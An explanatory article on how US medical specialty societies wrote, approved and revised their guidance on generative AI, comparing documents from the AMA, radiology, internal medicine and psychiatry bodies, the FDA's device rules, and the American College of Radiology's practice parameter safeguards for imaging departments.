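# How medical specialty societies wrote their guidance on generative AI

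## The societies, their documents and the technology

Medical specialty societies are membership bodies of physicians in a single field, such as radiology, pathology or psychiatry. They publish journals, hold meetings, lobby governments and issue guidance on how to practice in the field. Since 2023 several American societies have issued guidance on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content rather than only scoring or classifying its input. The most familiar kind is the large language model, a program such as the one behind ChatGPT that has learned from a great deal of text and can write and interpret language. Physicians already use these programs to write up office visits and answer patients' messages, and several companies are developing software that drafts entire imaging reports.

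### Societies, boards, regulators and insurers

The societies vary in size and membership. The American College of Radiology describes itself in the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a nonprofit professional society with more than 40,000 members, including radiation oncologists and medical physicists. The American College of Physicians reports a membership of 163,000 internists, subspecialists and medical students in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). The Society of General Internal Medicine (SGIM) works in the same field as the College of Physicians, so an internist may belong to both and receive guidance from each.

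Two other bodies matter here, although neither is strictly a specialty society. The American Medical Association (AMA) admits physicians from every field, and the American Psychological Association represents psychologists, who are not physicians. The latter shares the initials APA with the American Psychiatric Association, which represents psychiatrists, and the initials appear in the titles of documents from both.

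None of these societies can stop a physician from practicing. In the United States that power belongs to state medical boards, which grant and revoke licenses. A society can expel a member, but the expelled physician keeps the license. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device and for what purpose, but mostly does not regulate the practice of medicine. Health insurers choose what to pay for, and malpractice insurers choose which risks to cover and at what price. Societies have none of these powers and rely on their standing with their members and with the hospitals, lawmakers and courts that may use their guidance.

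Radiology separates advising from certifying less clearly. The American College of Radiology also runs a quality program, ARCH-AI, which recognizes imaging facilities that meet its requirements for using AI. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *SIIM* that a formal accreditation program will follow, with approval by the College's Council expected in spring 2027. Accreditation is not a license, but unlike a position statement, it involves an assessment that a facility can fail.

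### Kinds of document and their authority

Papers that carry a society's logo often don't represent the society's view, though readers tend to cite them as if they did. SGIM's *Process for Reviewing and Responding to Requests from Members for Endorsement* (2023) gives the clearest account of how the kinds of paper differ. It is a set of internal rules that includes sample wording for each kind. Other societies use other names and there is no common scale, so the order that follows is provisional.

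The approved position statement, which the AMA calls policy, ranks highest among the societies' documents. A society's governing body has voted for it, and it commits the whole society. SGIM requires the words "a Position Statement of the Society of General Internal Medicine" in the title so that the document's status is clear. Other societies use looser labels. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) is called a position statement in its own footnote. The line at the bottom, "Approved by Council June 2026," shows that it is an approved statement.

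A practice parameter is an approved American College of Radiology document on how to carry out a service. Its approval vote gives it the same rank as a position statement, and the College calls each parameter a policy statement, but it belongs a step lower because the College claims less for it. The preamble describes the parameter as an educational tool, not a set of inflexible rules, allows radiologists to depart from it on reasonable judgment, and cautions against using it in litigation. A department can do much more with a practice parameter, though, because it gives the manager a list of things to set up, while position statements largely state what societies want from members, companies and governments.

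A committee or task force usually writes a society's white papers. SGIM defines a white paper as an authoritative report that helps readers understand an issue, solve a problem or make a decision, and recognizes in its rules that readers may mistake the recommendations for society policy. The Council therefore reads each white paper before publication and chooses one of two sentences for the acknowledgments. One states that the Council supports the recommendations, and the other only acknowledges that the society helped with the work. Few people who cite a white paper have probably checked which sentence it contains.

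An article by members carries still less weight, even if a society committee wrote it and society staff helped. When SGIM has supported a research paper without endorsing it, the paper must include a statement that any recommendations do not represent the society's opinions.

Webinars and talks carry the least authority. A speaker's seat on a society committee adds expertise, but it doesn't authorize the speaker to represent the members. In September 2025 the College of American Pathologists hosted the webinar *Generative AI Use in Non-Billing Purposes* (Hattab, Gondim and Bumgardner, 2025). Gondim sits on the College's Artificial Intelligence Committee and Hattab on its Practice Management Committee, but an early slide states that the content is the panelists' opinion and not the College's position.

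After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the American Psychiatric Association sent its members an advisory, *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*. According to the news report *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*, the association's legal office and policy division wrote it. Such staff advice is quick to produce and useful to a worried clinician, but it ranks below the position statement that the association's trustees approved the following year. "Augmented intelligence" is the American Medical Association's preferred term for AI, which it chose to suggest that the machine assists physicians and does not replace them.

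### How generative AI differs from earlier medical AI

Most medical AI before 2022 performed a single task. The pathologists' webinar gave the example of a program that learns from many labeled images of cats and dogs to return the probability that an image shows a cat and the probability that it shows a dog. A typical radiology device works in roughly the same way, with "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung" as the labels.

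FDA's briefing paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that a generative model learns relationships among the words, pixels or other elements in its training data and uses them to make new content that resembles the data. The datasets are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. A model that developers can adapt to many tasks is called a foundation model, and the same one might underlie both a program that finds tumor tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The process that produces a correct sentence can also produce a false one that reads just as well. This is usually called hallucination, but confabulation is a better word because the model isn't perceiving anything.

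Open-ended output is hard to grade, unlike the output of a single-task program. Suppose a hospital tests a single-task program on 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. If the program flags 92 of those 100, its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) is 92%. If it raises no flag on 855 of the other 900, its specificity (the share of X-rays without a collapsed lung that it leaves unflagged) is 95%. These two numbers describe the program's accuracy, and another hospital can repeat the test on its own X-rays.

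A generative model that writes a full report on each X-ray may miss a collapsed lung, place it on the wrong side, report a rib fracture that isn't there, or hedge so much that the surgeon learns nothing. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error and how much weight to give each kind, and two sensible graders will give different scores.

Developers do produce figures for such systems. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, reported that the firm's draft reports contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The company based this figure on a checklist of 14 findings, so it measures omissions on that list but not how often a draft included something that wasn't there.

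Answers also vary for at least three reasons, which the guidance documents tend not to distinguish. First, a language model composes its answer in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks partly at random among the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. Second, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, summarizing the FDA's concerns, notes that small changes in a prompt can change the response and that nobody can test all possible prompts before launch. Third, vendors keep changing the product. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* stresses this reason, warning that a tool might answer differently on the same facts from one day, week or year to the next. Where the software allows it, users can reduce the first kind of variation by turning the randomness down,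 but this doesn't prevent changes that occur when a vendor replaces the model.

By August 2026 the FDA had conceded much of this. In a discussion paper, the agency's device center acknowledged that methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggested an alternative that borrows from how physicians qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, according to its web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

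### Which tools the FDA regulates

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The act excluded software for administrative support, general wellness, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that gives recommendations to a health professional, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for them. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), this last exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images. It also does not cover software for patients, which can still be a device under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support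 Software* (2026).

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the maker's intended use, so the same underlying model may be a device in one product and not in another. A language model that turns a recorded office visit into a note will probably count as administrative support, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds the agency's view of documentation tools still partly unclear. The same model becomes a device if it is adapted to read X-rays. A general chatbot that a physician consults about a difficult case was not built for a specific medical purpose, and the AMA placed ChatGPT and similar tools "well outside the definition of a regulated medical device."

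The number of authorized AI devices grew from 882 in May 2024, by the AMA's count, to more than 1,500 by September 2026. That month, a spokesperson for the federal health department told MedTech Dive that none of them was a generative device. Two clearances show how much that claim depends on the definition of "generative." *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (McGuireWoods, 2026) describes a diabetes program, cleared in December 2025, whose maker says it talks to patients through a large language model. The clearance summary treats the conversation as a way to collect data, and the software then carries out a treatment plan specified by a clinician, which is perhaps why officials don't count it as generative. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports on a chest X-ray tool derived from a foundation model. The tool detects and locates abnormalities,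 so an evaluator can still test it on each type of finding.

The word "unregulated" is therefore ambiguous in this literature. The American College of Radiology writes that foundation models which generate a "holistic output" are not currently regulated by the FDA for use in patient care. Read literally, that is misleading, because software that drafts a report from an image falls within the device definition. It lacks authorization, which Harrison.ai is seeking. The breakthrough designation in the company's press release offers a faster route through review but does not give it permission to sell. The maker of a chatbot or a note-writing tool, by contrast, may never need to apply.

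When the FDA clears an imaging device, the vendor must supply instructions for use that describe its purpose and how it performed in testing. A society could base its advice on that document, telling physicians to read it, stay within the intended use and check the results locally. A physician using a general chatbot has no such document, so societies could not base their chatbot advice on one. Psychiatry had the least documentation of this kind, because when Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *The AI Chatbot Is In* appeared, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health.

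### The main documents, 2018 to 2026

The AMA came first, with a 2018 policy that it announced as its first on AI, four years before ChatGPT. Representatives of five societies drafted the radiologists' large joint statement of January 2024. Although it came after ChatGPT, it resembles guidance from the earlier period, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) did not mention generative AI when announcing it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI* gives the exact date.

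Approval and publication can be months apart. The American College of Physicians' regents approved its first AI paper in February 2024, and the paper appeared in June (I.M. Matters, 2024). PsychiatryOnline reported the vote by the American Psychiatric Association's trustees, and the American College of Radiology announced its Council's vote in *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). The American College of Physicians' 2026 press release shortens the title of its ethics paper, but epocrates (2026) gives it in full.

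Among the approved statements of physicians' societies listed here, only SGIM's *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* (2024) is entirely about generative AI. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is also entirely about generative AI. Most of the other organizations covered it in their guidance on AI in general.

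| Date | Document | Issuing body | Kind | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Augmented Intelligence in Health Care (H-480.940) | AMA | Policy | Absent |
| 2019 | Augmented Intelligence in Health Care (H-480.939), with coverage and payment | AMA | Policy | Absent |
| 2023 | The Basics of Augmented Intelligence | American Psychiatric Association | Staff advisory | A part |
| November 2023 | Advocacy principles on AI | AMA | Principles approved by the Board of Trustees | A part |
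| 22 January 2024 | Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology | Five radiology societies, including RSNA | Joint statement | Barely mentioned |
| March 2024 | Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice and Research | American Psychiatric Association | Position statement | A part |
| 4 June 2024 (approved 20 February) | Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care | American College of Physicians | Policy position paper | A part |
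| November 2024 | Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care | AMA | Board report with new policy | A part |
| 12 November 2024 | Recommendations on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medicine | SGIM | Position statement | The subject |
| 23 September 2025 | Generative AI Use in Non-Billing Purposes | College of American Pathologists (host) | Webinar | The subject |
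| November 2025 | Health Advisory on Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications | American Psychological Association | Health advisory | The subject |
| May 2026 (effective 1 October) | Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence | American College of Radiology, with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) | Practice parameter | A part |
| 31 August 2026 | Ethics and Professionalism in Artificial Intelligence and Medical Practice | American College of Physicians | Ethics position paper | A part |

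## Drafting, approving and revising a statement

Usually, a small writing group reviews the evidence and drafts a society's statement, other members comment on the draft, and a governing body votes on it. The table compares how four societies handled these steps for their main AI documents.

| Step | American College of Physicians (2024) | SGIM (2024) | American College of Radiology (2026) | AMA (2024) |
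|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Five authors, for two committees | 21 authors, with five committees | 13 physicians from two societies | Board of Trustees, building on work by its Council on Legislation |
| Evidence | Laws, ethical principles, literature search | Expert consensus, published studies | Literature review, expert opinion | Published sources, advice from specialty societies and outside experts |
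| Comments | The College's boards and councils | The five committees | All College members and the partner society | Testimony online and at a hearing |
| Final vote | Board of Regents | Council | Council | House of Delegates |
| Next revision | No date | No date | Within five years | Whenever the House takes up a new proposal |

### Choosing the writers

Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (2024), the American College of Physicians' first AI paper, for two College committees. One deals with medical informatics (the use of computers and data in medicine) and the other with ethics, professionalism and human rights. Three of the five authors were College employees with degrees in law or public health, and the other two were physicians at universities. The paper lists the 26 committee members as contributors, not authors.

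SGIM recruited its writing group from within the society. Its *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* lists 21 authors, all with university, hospital or health system affiliations. None listed a technology company or a patient organization, although the statement recommends that technologists design their tools together with patients.

Three people worked on both documents. Matthew DeCamp co-wrote both, and two other SGIM authors, Kyle Karches and Lisa Rotenstein, sat on the College of Physicians' committees. The two governing bodies also voted only 45 days apart. Some overlap in membership is hard to avoid when few internists specialize in AI, but it makes agreement between the two societies weaker evidence of consensus than it seems.

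The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards Development and Revision Handbook* sets out more detailed rules. Any member may suggest a topic. The proposal form, *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards*, includes questions about whether a procedure is in widespread use outside academic centers and whether the technology has been in clinical use for at least three years. Imaging AI as a whole easily meets both tests, but a parameter on report-drafting models alone would probably have failed them, which may be one reason generative AI takes up only a small part of a broader document.

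Under the handbook, a writing committee should have at most 12 members, with equal numbers from each participating society. The AI committee had 13, ten from the American College of Radiology and three from its partner, SIIM, according to the version of the statement that went to the College's Council. A partner society may send fewer people than the College requests, which could explain the imbalance.

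All 13 writers are physicians, although the parameter also assigns duties to medical physicists, technologists, data scientists and administrators. The list of writers gives their degrees and societies but not their employers, which makes it harder to tell whether any had ties to AI companies. The College requires a partner society's nominees to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

### Reviewing the evidence

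For the College of Physicians, Daneshvar and colleagues reviewed laws, ethical principles and empirical studies. They searched databases including Google and Google Scholar for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "primary care." In their methods section, they don't report how many papers they found or how they chose among them, so nobody could repeat the search. This hardly matters for many of the College's positions, because no study can settle ethical questions such as whether patients should know that a physician used AI. It matters more for factual claims, such as their warning that relying on AI output without a basic understanding of the technology can be fatal.

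SGIM's writers chose their three main topics by consensus: clinical decisions, health system operations, and the patient-physician relationship. They then cited published studies on each, including several tests of generative models on diagnostic cases and a pilot in which a model drafted replies to patients' messages.

The radiologists cite less evidence on generative AI. The chair of a writing committee must complete a literature review before drafting starts, but the handbook also allows for expert opinion and "informal consensus." The Council version of the AI parameter has 13 references, none of which is a test of a generative model. Two are to the same article, and three others are to the College's own documents. The parameter's cautions about generative models may well be right, but they seem to rest mainly on the committee's judgment.

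The societies borrow from each other. The College of Physicians cited the AMA for the term "augmented intelligence." The AMA cited the College of Physicians and the College of Radiology as supporters of disclosing the use of AI to a physician or patient. The AMA and the College of Radiology also say, in almost the same words, that the person checking an AI tool's output should be a licensed physician who could provide the service without the tool. The number of societies that hold a view may therefore overstate how many arrived at it separately.

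### Collecting comments

The College of Physicians took comments from its governing boards and from councils of early-career physicians, residents, students and subspecialty societies. The paper doesn't mention comments from patients or the public.

Radiology has a longer comment stage called field review. According to the American College of Radiology's *Overview of Field Review process*, all members may comment, and a trainee's comment has the same weight as a board member's. The College can use only comments that propose specific wording, because it would have to guess what more general feedback meant. A radiologist who thinks the passage on generative AI is too short, for example, has to draft a longer one. This requirement makes a large volume of comments manageable, but it also favors members with the time and skill to draft policy.

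The AI draft was open for comment from 4 August to 26 September 2025. SIIM's members could also comment through their society's staff, as AuntMinnie reported in *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards*. A 40-member comment-reconciliation committee, which included all 13 writers, then decided which changes to accept. Under the College's rules, commenters could also join the committee.

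Two versions of the parameter give some idea of what this stage can change. What appears to be an earlier draft mentions pediatric imaging only once, in a list of records to keep. The Council version mentions children throughout and suggests rules for switching off a tool that performs badly on them. It also cites an article on the use of AI devices in children that Marla Sammer, a member of the reconciliation committee, had co-written.

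The passage on medical physicists also changed. They "may need to be involved" in bringing AI into a practice in the earlier draft, and are essential contributors in the later one. The reconciliation committee included four people listed with a PhD and no medical degree, whereas the writing committee had none. Neither version records who proposed which edit, so the link between these people and the changes is a plausible guess. Still, the differences suggest that the wider group made substantive edits.

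### The AMA's dispute of 2023–2024

The AMA sets policy in its House of Delegates, which meets every June and November. State and specialty societies submit resolutions, a reference committee hears testimony and makes recommendations, and the delegates vote to adopt each proposal, reject it or refer it to the Board of Trustees for further study. In 2018 the House adopted the AMA's first AI policy but referred an extra recommendation about funding AI in primary care. The Board responded in *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2019).

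The dispute over generative AI grew out of a resolution the House adopted in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. It directed the AMA to study the benefits and unforeseen consequences of large language models, propose state and federal regulations, and report back in June 2024. At the November 2023 meeting, a second resolution addressed the influence of language models on health policy and on scope of practice (which services each profession may provide).

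In November 2023, before the study was finished, the Board approved a set of advocacy principles from its Council on Legislation. According to the AMA, the principles covered oversight, disclosure, liability, data privacy and insurers' use of AI, and staff refined them with help from specialty societies and outside experts. The AMA could now take the principles to lawmakers, but the delegates had not yet voted on them.

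In June 2024 the Board presented a report that built on the principles and responded to both resolutions. A month earlier, the Texas delegation had submitted its own proposal, *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (American Medical Association, 2024), which listed 13 principles. One would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, and another called for regular updates. The reference committee recommended referring the Board's report. The Hospitalist reported that the delegates debated AI intensely, could not reach consensus and postponed their decision until November.

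Much of the argument concerned disclosure. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician and informatics specialist in Los Angeles, told the meeting that practicing clinicians can't know how every piece of technology works, and asked how many people present could tell when their own record system was using an algorithm. He wanted the AMA to seek more openness from the companies that sell the software. The AMA's later report summarized comments from other critics, who feared that hospitals would have to disclose every algorithm, including purely administrative ones. Some thought the proposal came close to requiring informed consent, or that telling patients about AI could damage their relationship with their physician.

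Steven Kroft, who edits the *American Journal of Clinical Pathology*, complained instead that the report had left out the threat to medical research, since language models make fake papers easier to write and harder for editors to catch. Such papers can then become part of the evidence physicians use to choose treatments.

The Board's revised report of November 2024 kept disclosure but limited it to AI that directly affects medical decisions and treatment recommendations at the point of care, which excludes much office software. The Board also stated that disclosure should not be confused with informed consent. It discussed fraudulent papers and asked journals to set clear rules on AI, as Kroft would have wanted. The policy also lists what developers should disclose to buyers, which is similar to Libby's suggestion.

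The House adopted the policy on 12 November 2024, 17 months after its original request. The policy calls for disclosure of certain uses of AI "to both physicians and/or patients." This wording reads like a compromise, and it leaves unclear whether patients must be told.

The five-month postponement gave the AMA a usable definition of its most disputed term, and the Board's principles were available in the meantime. The delay seems to have been worthwhile, although the AMA did not side with the critics who thought any disclosure to patients was a mistake.

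The AMA may look more divided than the other societies only because it argues in public. The College of Radiology also records the calls in which its committees resolve comments, but its staff delete the recordings and notes once the committee approves the new draft. Outsiders can compare drafts, as above, but can't find out who objected to what.

### Voting and publishing

In radiology, most of the bargaining happens before the American College of Radiology's Council votes. The Council adopts College policy and votes on many documents at once through a consent calendar, a list of items that pass together unless someone asks to discuss one separately. It approved all 39 parameters and standards presented in 2025 and another 29 in 2026, when the AI parameter was among the documents before it. These figures don't show how many documents the Council amended first. A partner society that dislikes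 an amendment can ask for a committee to work out compromise wording. If that fails, the society can withdraw its name, and the College may then publish the document alone. SIIM kept its name on the AI parameter, which the College announced as a joint document.

At the two internists' societies, an approved statement became available to members only when a journal published it. The College of Physicians' regents voted on 20 February 2024, and the paper came out 105 days later, on 4 June. SGIM's Council voted on 5 April 2024, and its statement came out 221 days later, on 12 November.

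AI companies released several major models during these gaps. Anthropic's Claude 3 (4 March) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (13 May) came out during the College of Physicians' wait. GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 (18 April), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) and OpenAI's o1-preview (12 September), an early example of a model trained to reason at length before answering, came out during SGIM's longer wait.

How much the delay between drafting and publication mattered depends on what a statement contains. The College of Physicians' positions are broad principles, such as that AI should complement physicians' decisions and not replace them, and a new model doesn't make them obsolete. SGIM's statement was more likely to become outdated. It urged readers to try the tools themselves to appreciate their power and limitations, and a physician who did so in November would have found noticeably better models than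 its writers could have used in the spring. The test results that SGIM cited also came from older models.

One reference in SGIM's text has an access date of 13 June 2024, ten weeks after the Council voted to approve the statement, so somebody was still editing at least the reference list.

Drafting and review add to the wait for publication. The College of Physicians' paper cites a web page accessed in July 2023, which suggests at least seven months of work before the vote. In radiology, comments on the AI parameter closed on 26 September 2025, the Council voted in May 2026, and the document took effect on 1 October 2026. Members' last routine chance to propose changes therefore came more than a year before the parameter applied. They could still raise points at the virtual meeting in April 2026, but the College of Radiology warns that proposals made so late may not get full consideration.

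### Revising the text

The College of Physicians dealt with the pace of change partly by postponing fuller comment on generative AI. Daneshvar and colleagues wrote that their recommendations would inform the College's advocacy on the technology, but that it was "too early to comment on its full scope and implications." They promised that the College would return to the subject as the technology matured. The College published its second AI paper, on ethics and professionalism, on 31 August 2026, a little over two years after the first. Its title and subject make it a new paper rather than a scheduled revision, and the College had set no date for it in 2024. SGIM also expects its recommendations to evolve but gives no timetable.

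The College of Radiology reviews each parameter every five years, or sooner if the document meets its criteria for early revision, which would put the AI parameter's next routine review in 2031. The writers evidently saw that this could be too long to wait, because the Council version includes a commitment, absent from the earlier draft, to revise the parameter as AI for diagnostic imaging evolves. Some of its content will need revision soon. For example, the parameter states that nobody in the United States is marketing foundation models that produce a complete reading of an image for patient care, and a single FDA authorization could make that out of date.

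An early revision would still be slow, because it goes through the same annual cycle as a new document. If the College decided in October 2026 to revise the parameter, the handbook's calendar would give the writers until July 2027 to draft. Members would comment in August and September, and the Council would vote in the spring of 2028. The new text would take effect in October 2028, two years after the decision. Changes to the procedure are also slow to take effect. Siebert (2023) explained in *Improving Our Process to Achieve High-Quality Standards* that the Council approved a new method of reviewing parameters in 2022, but the College could not fully apply it until the 2024 cycle because of the lead time for writing and comments.

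The College of Physicians had no fixed revision cycle and took slightly more than two years to publish its second paper, which is a long time for guidance on generative AI. A five-year limit at least guarantees that someone will look at the document again. For passages that date as quickly as the one on foundation models, a short supplement that the College could update between full reviews would probably work better than either approach.

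The AMA can move faster because its delegates may bring a new resolution to any meeting, though not every resolution passes. The College of Radiology supported one on making AI's reasoning easier to explain, but in June 2025 the House declined to adopt it because existing policies already covered the subject, according to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025). A year later the House adopted further policy on AI in insurers' coverage decisions, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*.

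The AMA describes its 2024 policy as a supplement to those of 2018 and 2019, which remain in place. It also has separate policies on AI misinformation and on insurers' use of AI to review claims, so a physician who wants to know its position on a language model may have to read several policies together.

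## Choosing risks and safeguards in radiology

Radiologists were using AI years before ChatGPT, mostly software that detected one thing at a time. In a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2025) wrote that radiology accounted for more than 75% of the roughly 1,000 authorized AI devices. The radiology societies therefore knew a good deal about choosing, testing and monitoring detection tools when they turned to generative AI. They mostly applied the same methods to it, though some of those methods work poorly for software that generates text.

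### The five-society statement

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, presented the views of societies in the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Five journals published the statement. John Mongan, one of the authors, told RSNA that it would help radiologists use the AI already available and help developers and regulators improve it. When Mongan and his co-authors wrote the statement, most available AI was software that finds or measures abnormalities. The opening sections mention AI-written reports only twice, once as a subject of research and once among "newer approaches."

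They discuss the risks of detection software at more length. A model may do worse on patients who differ from those in its training data, and radiologists often can't tell how it reached its answer. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which they expect to be worse when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff. They want hospitals to check a tool's accuracy on their own patients before using it and to keep checking for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy.

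Some of this advice suits generative AI, although it was written with other software in mind. Where nobody can explain a model's output, Brady and colleagues suggest a higher standard of evidence, such as tests at several hospitals or in real clinical use. They also point out that how to measure a tool's performance depends on how radiologists use it. A tool can read an image before, alongside or after the radiologist, or it can sort the queue. Software that drafts a report reads first, and it matters a great deal for monitoring that the radiologist sees the draft before forming an opinion.

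The European Society of Radiology, one of the five societies behind the joint statement, then turned to the European Union's AI Act. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the society's recommendations for putting the act into effect. Elmar Kotter and Daniel Pinto dos Santos worked on both the paper and the joint statement. ACR instead wrote instructions for imaging departments.

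### The practice parameter's scope

The draft parameter that the American College of Radiology (ACR) put to its Council in 2026 covers software that detects, sorts, diagnoses or measures, as well as AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device, including generative tools for images and text. The broad scope makes sense because, as ACR noted in another comment letter, the FDA has authority over only some clinical AI. The Council may have changed details before its vote, but ACR (2026) described the same main steps when it announced the approved parameter: choosing tools, evaluating them before deployment, monitoring their performance over time and protecting patients' privacy.

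The guidance excludes 3D printing, software for billing and scheduling, and AI that helps to acquire or reconstruct images, for example to shorten an MRI scan. Reconstruction software still affects diagnostic AI, because it changes the images that diagnostic tools receive. The guidance partly addresses this by asking medical physicists to assess how changes in equipment and scanning protocols affect AI tools, and by asking practices to include very-low-dose and AI-processed images in their tests where appropriate.

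### Safeguards for an imaging department

A practice starts by forming a governance group. At least one member is an imaging physician who can lead it, and the others come from the technical, administrative and legal sides. A radiologist who wants a new tool takes the request to this group and, if a member, takes no part in the decision. The group keeps minutes that record any risks it has accepted and the conditions for returning to an earlier version or retiring the tool.

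The practice also keeps an inventory of every AI tool in use, with its version, intended patients, test results, training records and monitoring data. Without a version number, nobody can tell whether a run of bad results began with a vendor's update. ACR also wants vendors to notify customers before releasing a new version, and it requires further training for users after each change.

Local acceptance testing means checking a tool on the practice's own data to see whether it meets the practice's expectations. The images should come from different scanners and vary in quality, and the practice should agree on its targets before it sees any results. ACR sets no pass mark or minimum number of cases. If a practice tests a tool on X-rays that include 20 collapsed lungs and the tool finds 18, the measured sensitivity is 90%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which is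 too wide to show whether the tool is excellent or mediocre.

Pooling data across hospitals helps with this problem, and ACR runs a registry called Assess-AI to do it. ACR says the registry collects the AI tool's results, anonymized patient demographics, exam details and output from radiology reports. A hospital can compare its tool's performance with a national benchmark from other sites that use AI for the same task. The 12 tasks ACR named are all defined findings or measurements, such as brain hemorrhage, misplaced tubes, bone age and breast density, and do not include report drafting.

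Somebody needs the authority to take a failing tool offline. ACR leaves each practice to decide who, and suggests no general threshold for acting. It is more specific about children, whose bodies and scans can differ a lot from those in an adult dataset. A practice that treats both adults and children but buys an adult-only tool should record why, and what it will do for the patients the tool excludes. Before using such a tool on children, the practice should test it on children's images. ACR also suggests rules for stopping use if performance falls significantly in children, the system repeatedly sends children's exams to the wrong place, or radiologists keep overruling the output. Practices should also review what parents and adolescents can see in the patient portal, since a wrong AI result could frighten a family.

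Many of these safeguards are stricter than in what appears to be the American College of Radiology's earlier draft.

| Safeguard | Earlier draft | Council version |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a tool | A clinical champion from outside the governance group | A qualified end-user, who may be a member but should step aside |
| Monitoring | Some mechanism to track performance | Continuous monitoring, with reports on accuracy, drift and patient subgroups |
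| Overruled AI results | Practices may track them | Practices should log them in a standard form |
| Registries | Named only as something IT staff may connect to | Practices should submit data or compare results |
| Further training | Encouraged after a period of use | Required after each new version or change of use |
| Taking a tool offline | No named authority or stopping rules | Practice decides who has authority; stopping rules suggested for children |
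| Generative AI | Extra oversight | Extra oversight, in nearly the same words |

The last row is surprising because the revision tightened the rules for ordinary tools but hardly changed the passages on the newest kind.

### Generative AI and foundation models

ACR covers generative AI in a short section on software that the FDA does not regulate, alongside models that hospitals build themselves. The section names large language models, vision-language models (which handle images as well as text) and foundation models. ACR recommends additional oversight for all of them. It says this may require more resources for monitoring, extra review by legal, compliance and privacy staff, and review by an institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in research. It doesn't explain what the extra monitoring should measure.

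This works reasonably well for tools that handle only text. For example, when a language model turns a radiologist's dictated findings into a short conclusion, the radiologist has just looked at the images and can spot a mistake in a few lines of text. The FDA may never review such a tool, so the hospital's review could be the only one. ACR's privacy rules also help by restricting AI to approved networks, devices and users, and by calling for a signed agreement with the vendor before deployment if identifiable patient data will be involved. A radiologist who pastes a report into a personal chatbot account would break both rules.

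Software that drafts a report from an image fits the unregulated section less well. Sixteen months before the Council's vote, ACR had told the FDA that many clinical uses of generative AI would probably be radiology devices, and gave draft reporting as its example. The section covers such a tool only until the FDA authorizes it. After that, the recommendation of extra oversight would seem to no longer apply, although the text would be just as hard to check.

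ACR's separate paragraph on foundation models that produce a whole reading of an image would still apply. It raises fair concerns about drift, unpredictability, limited clinical validation, and unclear regulation and malpractice liability. The ordinary steps help with drift, since a practice that records versions and tracks accuracy over time has some chance of noticing it, but they do little about unpredictability. A practice could run the same X-ray through a model five times and see how much the draft changes, but ACR doesn't suggest this or any other test.

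Regulation is still unclear. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for comments on assessing the risk of generative devices along two axes and on handling foundation models. Comments closed on 19 October. The ACR told members that its experts were preparing a response for radiology.

ACR's list of concerns omits confabulation and automation bias, but ACR did address false output in its 2025 letter to a regulator. There it asked for three measurements once a generative device is in use: how its text compares with an expert-validated reference, how often it hallucinates in clinical work, and how consistent it is across similar cases. ACR also wanted monitoring to track the differences between each AI draft and the final report that a physician approves. A department trying out a drafting tool would get more practical help from this letter than from the parameter that ACR wrote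 for departments. Perhaps ACR saw no need for such detail in the parameter because it believed that nobody was selling such a tool.

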